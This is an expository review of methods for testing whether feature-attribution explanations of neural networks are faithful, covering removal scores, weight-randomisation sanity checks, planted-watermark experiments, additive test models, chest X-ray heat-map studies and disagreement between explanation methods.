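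In 2025, Steve Azzolin and colleagues studied graph networks, which are neural networks that take linked points as input, such as the atoms of a molecule. They expressed the existing faithfulness scores as versions of one formula with adjustable parameters and recommended choosing the parameters to suit the task. They also doubted that faithfulness is always a sensible goal for these networks, because some respond to every detail of the graph. For those networks, the only explanation with a perfect score is the entire graph, which is uninformative.

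Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, also in 2025, compared many fidelity scores and judged some "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". For language models, Chun Sik Chan and colleagues examined in 2022 how often a faithful explanation does better than a random one on each score. This is a sensible minimum test, but it requires some independent reason to call an explanation faithful. Given Hooker and colleagues' results, coming from an established method is not reason enough.

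### Three choices behind a score

The usual reaction to these findings is to look for a better score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement would survive even if every score worked perfectly. They construct a model with four features, all present, and a score of 20 for the output. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 and 4 lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three attributions, using the two highest features of each as its rationale:

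| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one metric. The first matches the four individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But the model scores only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone, and 7 with features 2 and 3 alone. Removing features 3 and 4 gives the highest comprehensiveness because it leaves only features 1 and 2. The reversals don't come from sampling error, since there is none, or from an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

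Shanklin and colleagues break such scores down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form. Comprehensiveness and the version averaged over several removal sizes differ only in the altered inputs. A score called PGI counts any change in the output as favourable, while comprehensiveness counts only falls. If perturbing the top feature raises the model's confidence by 0.3, this improves the explanation's result under PGI but worsens it under a signed score.

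How a test combines its results also matters. Infidelity averages the squared errors of the predicted changes, while faithfulness correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true changes. Doubling every number in a perfect attribution would raise its infidelity from 0 but leave its correlation at 1. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

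From this they conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". A faithful explanation is supposed to be accurate about the model, but a list of features isn't a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy. People can take the list to mean that the output depends on these features or that these features are enough to produce it. As with AND and OR, one of these claims can be true while the other is false. On this view, an evaluator should ask which claim the explanation is taken to make in the setting where people use it.

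### The case of US credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test this approach on a legal requirement. When an American lender refuses credit, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. The lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but the requirement still stands. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants improve their record or correct mistakes in it.

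Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two model scores among the factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices exactly as one faithfulness score would, and they ask whether the legal setting justifies two of its design choices.

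A reference close to the approval boundary is fairly clearly the better choice, and the procedure allows it. The researchers' illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on each predictor. But a notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant, and she needs to know where she fell short of the standard. One example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score.

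Factors that act together are harder to rank. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default (the model's measure of risk) by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors, but an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check that entry for a mistake.

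The same numbers are enough to work out what comprehensiveness and sufficiency would recommend, which Shanklin and colleagues don't do:

| Reasons in the notice | Shapley total | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit use and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The Shapley notice scores better on sufficiency, while the notice with credit use and delinquency (or, equally, credit history and delinquency) scores better on comprehensiveness. Here, comprehensiveness would better serve an applicant who wants to know what to fix. But that doesn't make it the right score for every notice. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, as in the OR model, a notice that named only one of them would score zero on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that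 there are competing considerations about interactions in this setting and no rule to settle them.

### An incomplete concept or a bad measurement?

Two scores could correlate weakly, as Tomsett and colleagues found, because each measures a different claim perfectly or because both are very noisy. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can hold the claim fixed and vary only details that should be irrelevant to it. If the ranking of explanations changes, the score is a poor measure of that claim.

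By this standard Shanklin and colleagues are right about comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two scores measure different things, and in the four-feature model they disagree even though every number is exact. Which score matters depends on who is reading the explanation. Subhash and colleagues observe that a loan applicant needs a list without false positives, because she will act on it, whereas a scientist looking for new protein interactions may prefer extra candidates to missed ones.

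Their account does not justify ROAR's higher scores for randomly placed rectangles than for randomly scattered pixels, since no reasonable reading of "faithful" makes the rectangles a better explanation of a network. Nor does anyone read a heat map as a claim about how quickly the classifier recovers from a blurred image. These are faults of measurement that choosing a setting would not fix. Shanklin and colleagues leave some room for this, allowing that the value that replaces a removed feature may be part of the claim in one setting and a technicality in another. The reference profile is part of the claim in the bank's case, while the choice between grey and black in a photograph is usually a technicality.

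Each view is correct about a different kind of disagreement, and the practical danger is confusing the two kinds. A developer whose explanation does badly on one score can always say that the score is based on the wrong specification and report another. In the four-feature example, that would let the developer of any of the three attributions say that theirs ranks first. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the developer to state what the explanation is meant to show, and which score tests that, before anyone computes the results.

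## Tests in which the correct explanation is known in advance

Removal scores often disagree, and researchers cannot settle the disagreement for an ordinary network because they do not know what it relied on. They have therefore designed tests in which they know at least part of the answer beforehand. In one, they destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change. In another, they start with a model that they have forced to rely on a particular feature.

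### Scrambling a network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noted that some heat maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces sharp changes in brightness in a photograph. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so its output can't explain any network's decision. But someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may well think the network based its decision on the bird. The paper proposes two tests that an edge detector would fail.

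The better-known test replaces a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the input and making a new heat map at each stage. By the end, none of the learned weights remain, so a heat map that depends on them should look quite different from the original.

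The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95% of the labels right. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a heat map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on shuffled diagnoses, the map could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

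Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop hardly changed when the weights became random. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values while working back from output to input, and people like it because its maps look clean. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's, also failed this test. In the shuffled-label test, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten zero.

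The result for integrated gradients and gradient × input depends on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the attributions. The bird stayed recognisable in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute values of the attributions before and after randomisation stayed highly rank-correlated. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient term by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues argue that the input dominates the product. In an image of a white digit on a background of zeros, every background pixel gets zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit appears even if the gradient is pure noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries its structure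 into the map. They add that conclusions from the image tests do not transfer directly to text.

### Three objections to the test

The result of a test can depend on the choice of task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network therefore relies on the digit, and an untrained one probably responds to it too. The correct maps for the two networks would then be similar, so it is not an error for a method to produce similar maps.

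They designed tasks without this problem. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on such pairs. With both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both pictures, so both methods pass. The evidence is mostly a set of example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop's output depends on the model. That doesn't make the method useful on ordinary photographs. If a trained network and a scrambled one produce the same map of a bird, the map may be correct for both, but the user can't learn from it what the training did.

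The way the test measures similarity is a more serious problem. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the removal test. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and shares it out among the inputs.

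Part of the reason lies in the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are. It compares two heat maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the attributions within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole fraction is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success. A program that ignored the model and printed fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass.

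Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output backwards, because much of the network stays intact for most of the test. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If random weights connect two equally large groups of units to a unit in the next layer, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's, the stronger group will usually dominate. When its contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3% by their formula.

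Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer in a ResNet-34 network, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. LRP's map also changed little, as a faithful map should if the model has barely changed.

Five of the six researchers behind this paper helped invent LRP, one of the methods that benefits from the criticism. But that interest doesn't affect the algebra of SSIM. The researchers accept the principle behind the test, but want it used only to check whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

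### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to preserve more of the randomisation test. One of their versions randomises the network's layers starting from the input, and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

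Their other version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the attributions of a map $e$ into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. It then randomises the whole network, makes a new map $\hat e$, and reports

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The idea is that a random network should give a more disordered map. By this score, Guided Backprop ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. However, the score is computed from a histogram, which doesn't record where the pixels are. If the highlighted area moved from the bird to the sky and the values otherwise stayed the same, the score would be zero.

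Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three versions from 0 to 1 by checking whether the results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, but no version scored above 0.74. In some settings a random attribution still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every real method they tested gave at least somewhat different results when the weights were randomized, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That test therefore does little to distinguish between established methods, though an edge detector would still fail it.

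A designer can also build a method specifically to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP to compare the gradients for all possible labels and set some pixels to zero. The modified methods pass, but the paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps. The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, again from the deepest layers to the shallowest, and found more similarity with one correlation coefficient than with another.

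### Planting a watermark, step by step

A randomisation test can show that an explanation depends on the model, but showing that it identifies the right feature requires knowing in advance which feature is right. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a realistic case. X-rays come from a general hospital and from a cancer centre, and the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of each image. A model could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp, and a doctor would want a heat map to reveal this.

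If a timestamp is added to the cancer cases, a model trained on them may still ignore it and use genuine signs of disease. A heat map that doesn't highlight the timestamp is then correct. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier work had wrongly assumed which features a model used. A 2020 study by Adebayo and others paired each animal in a dog-or-bird task with its own kind of background and assumed that the model relied on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with only the animal, with only the background, and with both. They make a similar complaint about *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), whose models could have ignored a foreground object that was supposed to matter.

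Their own procedure removes the alternative. Take photographs of two birds that are easy to confuse, the common tern and Forster's tern. Toss a coin for each photograph and let the coin decide its new label, whatever the species. Then add a watermark to every photograph labelled "positive":

| Species | New label (coin toss) | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Common tern | positive | yes |
| Common tern | negative | no |
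| Forster's tern | positive | yes |
| Forster's tern | negative | no |

The bird now carries no information about the label, and the watermark carries all of it. Next, train a network on these photographs and test it on new ones prepared in the same way. A network that uses only the birds can expect to get half of them right. It might do better by luck, but luck has limits. Zhou and colleagues had 100 test photographs of each species. If a network that ignored the watermark had a 50% chance of being right each time, the probability of getting at least 190 out of 200 right would be

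$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,0.5^{200}<10^{-43}.$$

A network with 95% accuracy is therefore using the watermark. One can check this by erasing the watermark from a positive photograph and seeing whether the network's label flips.

The experimenter then makes a heat map and calculates what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the watermark area. The share should be nearly 100%, even for negative photographs, because the network can identify them only by the lack of a watermark in that area. If positive photographs had a watermark at the top and negative ones had a watermark at the bottom, the experimenter would have to count both areas, since a network might check only the top.

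### How well the methods found what was planted

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks, some using a watermark and others using blurring, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy reached 95% accuracy. Of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on altered areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. None of the other four came consistently close to 100%.

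The results varied a lot with the type of alteration. Maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing, so a user could easily misunderstand why a network gave a negative answer. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks through training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the planted feature, so that feature's share of the attribution should rise too. This trend was clear for SHAP with watermarks, but weak or noisy in most other combinations of method and alteration.

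A small feature can receive a low share of the attribution even when a user would notice it on the map. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of an image and each of its pixels gets ten times the attribution of any other pixel. Anyone looking at the map would notice the watermark at once, but its share is only about 17%, because the faint attributions over the other 98% of the image add up.

For text, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, gave them random labels, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network had to rely on these words to predict the labels, and its accuracy was over 97%. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. They made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9%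 of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs, although all the networks were about equally accurate. One likely reason for the low attention to articles is that the network blends each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so information from "the" can reach the output through the word next to it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol that Bastings and colleagues developed in 2022 for debugging text classifiers. The experimenter plants particular words as shortcuts, verifies that the trained model uses them, and checks whether an explanation ranks them near the top. Ranking avoids the problem with small features, because weak attributions to other words do not count against the method. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) similarly uses word attributions to detect shortcuts. It compares LIME and integrated gradients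 with a new method that finds the attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between words) whose output the shortcut changes, then traces their effect back to individual words.

Two designs from 2026 allow for models that rely only partly on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each level. As the share rises, the classifiers do worse on clean images than on images with the block, which confirms that they rely more on the block. A faithful method should then give steadily less attribution to the real contents of the image. The test doesn't require the attribution to reach a particular value, so it can't reveal a method whose values are all too large.

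*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that take both an image and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a decision. A marker planted in the image raised the image's share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a line beginning "Site:" planted in the text raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. On a radiology dataset, a planted hospital mark moved most of the attribution from the text to the image. The paper's method compares each input's shares with those of a reference group and flags the unusual ones. It flagged all the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

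These figures are encouraging, but they come from the inventors' own test, which had at most 15 inputs in each group. Even if none of 15 clean inputs raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. The method also needs a reference group in which the shortcut is not common. If every X-ray from a hospital carries its mark, and most of the reference X-rays come from that hospital, a model's reliance on the mark will look normal.

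### Models whose contributions anyone can compute

An experimenter can also skip the training data and write down the model itself. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate terms, such as

$$F(x)=x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4).$$

Each term contributes its value to the output. There is no single correct way to divide the value of a term with two features, like the logarithm here, between them, so Carmichael and Scheirer group the features that share terms and compare only the totals. In this example $x_1$ and $x_4$ form one group, and an explanation is correct if their attributions add up to the value of the whole formula.

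They generated 2,000 formulas of this kind, and all the explanation methods got worse as the formulas gained features and interactions. They then trained additive models on four real datasets. The table gives the cosine distance between the true contributions and those given by the explanations, which is 0 if they are in the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. PDP averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed, MAPLE fits a local linear model much as LIME does, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features.

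| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Reoffending, smooth curves | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Credit, smooth curves | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
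| Credit, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP scores far better than the other methods, but the test suits it unusually well. Shapley values are linear and complete, so the values for each term add up to that term's output minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would get a perfect score on every model in the study. SHAP's errors presumably come from estimating those values. The comparison also uses totals for each group, so it can't detect the problem with the AND and OR loan models, where the total for the pair was right but the way it was divided hid the difference between the models.

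These tests can penalize LIME for a correct answer. If a model contains the term $x^2$ and $x=3$, the true contribution is 9. A perfect local line at that point has a slope of 6, and multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives 18. The test counts this as an error, although 6 correctly describes how the output responds to a small change in $x$. SHAPR loses points for a similar reason, since it can credit a feature that is merely correlated with one the model uses. Even when the formula is known, the experimenter has to decide what an attribution should mean before judging it wrong.

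Another result of the study is less open to this objection. Each explanation's contributions add up to a prediction of the model's output, so Carmichael and Scheirer could check whether the methods that predicted the output accurately also had accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the dataset and model, so accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate contributions.

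### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that ordinary neural networks have more interactions than their test models do, so nobody should expect a method that fails on an additive model to succeed on an ordinary network. Their argument is convincing when a method fails by its own standard, as SHAP does when its estimates differ from the exact Shapley values, but less so for LIME, whose apparent failure may disappear if the user reads its coefficients as slopes.

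The watermark experiments don't depend on a definition in this way, because hardly any reading of "important" would let a heat map favour the bird when only the watermark matters. But the networks in them are unusual. Coin-toss labels force a network to rely on one artificial feature, while an ordinary network can draw on many overlapping ones. Zhou and colleagues explored the cases in between by keeping each original label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the bird can then be right at most a fraction $r$ of the time. For a network with perfect accuracy, the Shapley value of the watermark, as a share of the total, must be at least

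$$1.5-r.$$

With coin-toss labels, $r$ is 0.5 and the share must be 100%. At $r=0.8$ any share of at least 70% is acceptable, and with the original labels any share of at least 50% is. The correct answer therefore becomes less definite as the model becomes more realistic. SHAP's attributions for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, but even SHAP showed no such trend for the other alterations.

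The person scoring these experiments also knows exactly which area of the image to check, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a user without that knowledge would notice anything. Explanations would be most valuable for shortcuts that nobody suspects, because a developer who already suspects that a model uses a watermark can add it to some images, remove it from others, and measure the effect without a heat map. Zhou and colleagues found no method that reliably picked out the less visible alterations, which are the ones people are most likely to need help with.

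They advise developers to do a "dry run" by planting a known feature in the data, training a model that has to use it, and trying out the explanation method before applying it to the real model. This test can resemble the real task more closely, because the developer can use the same kind of images and type of network. Scientists have built synthetic benchmarks for climate data with a similar aim, and researchers plant hints in questions to test the explanations language models write for their own answers. A dry run is better at ruling a method out than at approving it. If a method misses a watermark that the network certainly uses, the developer has good reason not to rely on it for that kind of model. But a method that finds the watermark may still miss a slight change of hue that comes from one hospital's scanner.

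## Studies of explanations in medicine, science and other fields

Developers can test an explanation method on a feature they planted, but nobody knows in advance what a model built for actual use relies on. Researchers therefore need something else to compare its explanations with. In medicine, they have mostly used areas that radiologists marked. Other researchers have compared explanation methods with one another or built artificial data that resemble the real data of their field.

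### Heat maps for chest X-rays

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes why heat maps appeal to doctors, who could use them to see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the areas match. They trained networks to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and tested seven heat-map methods on 668 X-rays. They used three network architectures for three of the methods and one for the other four. Two radiologists outlined every finding present. A separate group then did the same, which showed how well experts agree.

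The stricter of the two scores is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area that either covers. The other, the hit rate, measures only how often the hottest point of the map lies inside the first radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM did best overall, but in the July 2022 version of the study its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did 56.1% better than the second group.

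Grad-CAM's maps locate findings on X-rays poorly, partly because their resolution is low. Each map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels across, far too coarse to trace a thin tube. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (it scored 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. The maps were generally worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

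Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods with two network architectures. They used two datasets, one with 246 test X-rays showing a collapsed lung and the other with 601 showing pneumonia. They scored each map by how well it ranked the pixels inside the area marked as abnormal above those outside, with 1 as a perfect score. As a baseline, they also scored the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

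| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average marked area | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by adding whole regions at a time, was the only method that clearly beat the average area on either dataset. SmoothGrad maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia markings better than those from the trained network.

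Arun and colleagues also repeated the weight-randomisation test, and some of their results were the reverse of those Adebayo and colleagues had reported for ordinary photographs. Guided Backprop passed on both datasets, the plain gradient failed on the collapsed-lung images, and XRAI failed on both datasets. The criterion for passing probably explains much of the difference. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. This is easy for a method whose maps look much the same for every patient and hard for one with noisy maps, because two patients' noisy maps already have almost nothing in common.

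For their remaining two criteria, Arun and colleagues compared maps from separately trained networks. When they trained the same architecture twice on the collapsed-lung data, the similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. All eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria. However, low similarity between the maps is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the image, and faithful maps of them would then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not be the same, and treat consistency as desirable for other reasons.

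Other kinds of scan have produced similar or worse results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had made them. He rated 37 as highlighting the right slice and none as pointing to the core of the lesion. The paper proposes a rival method, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes a comparison of 13 methods on a network that diagnoses three diseases from images of the retina, but notes that there are still few systematic evaluations in medicine.

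### When overlap with a radiologist tests faithfulness

Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to scores based on human markings applies here too. A heat map scores low if it correctly shows that the network uses something outside the marked area, but it also scores low if it fails to show that the network uses the diseased area. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell these two cases apart.

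A network could easily use something outside the area that radiologists mark. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to predict a collapsed lung from the tube. Arun and colleagues note that much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. They add that a network could pick up signs that a patient is in hospital, such as the look of an image from a portable X-ray machine, and these have no particular location.

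Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays but used the wrong areas of the image. Heat maps highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. Anyone who scored the heat maps against a radiologist's outlines of the lungs would have concluded that the maps were bad, even though the networks did use the markers that the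 maps highlighted.

High overlap can also mislead. In Arun and colleagues' study, the average marked area matched the pneumonia markings better than seven of the eight methods did, although it has no connection with any network, because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heat maps with the areas radiologists looked at and found the same problem. The correlation between radiologists' gaze was 0.63, and the best Grad-CAM map reached 0.44. With a score designed to discount patterns that all the images share, the agreement between radiologists fell to 0.03. Radiologists seem to look at most chest X-rays in much the same way, so a map can resemble their gaze without being specific to the patient.

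The overlap score therefore tests faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the network uses the areas the radiologists marked. Otherwise, it tests the network and the explanation together. That is still useful to a hospital that wants software to locate disease, and for that purpose the results are discouraging. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease directly. This requires expert outlines as training data, and people use heat maps partly to avoid the expense of those outlines. If a separate network makes the diagnosis, the locating network would also show a doctor only where the pneumonia is, not whether the diagnosis was based on that area.

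### Biomolecular data and climate maps

BenchXAI, a software package that Jacqueline Metsch and Anne-Christin Hauschild published in 2025, runs fifteen explanation methods on clinical records, on medical images and signals, and on biomolecular data. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that combine gradient-based attribution with Shapley values did well on all three types of data. Guided Backprop was among the methods that did poorly on some tasks.

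Climate scientists have made more use of artificial data with a known answer. In 2022 Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues generated maps that imitate patterns of sea-surface temperature. They calculated an output for each map by adding up a separate function of the temperature at every grid point, so they knew what each point contributed. They then trained a network to predict the output and compared its heat maps with the true contributions. Some methods came close, while others lost basic information, such as whether a point had raised or lowered the output. The design has the same limit as Carmichael and Scheirer's additive models, because the formula includes no interactions between grid points, while real weather involves interactions between distant places. In later work the group stressed that attributions for one prediction can change greatly with the baseline, since each baseline amounts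 to a different scientific question.

Philine Bommer and colleagues studied networks that predict the decade from a map of annual temperatures. They scored explanations of these networks on five properties, including faithfulness and sensitivity to randomised weights. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation scored well on faithfulness but badly on sensitivity to randomised weights, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did the reverse. Binder and colleagues found the same pattern for layer-wise relevance propagation on photographs, but in their study the method clearly beat integrated gradients and gradient × input on the removal test, so climate scientists can't simply adopt a ranking from computer vision.

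### How often methods disagree

Most people who use explanations have no expert markings or artificial data to check them against, but they can run several methods and see whether the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always do this. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output.

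Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into scores. Suppose two methods explain why a bank refused a loan, and the signs show whether a feature pushed towards refusal:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bankruptcy (+) | bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | income (−) | debts (+) |
| 3 | debts (+) | age (+) |

Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only bankruptcy has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only debts has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature has both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two other scores compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

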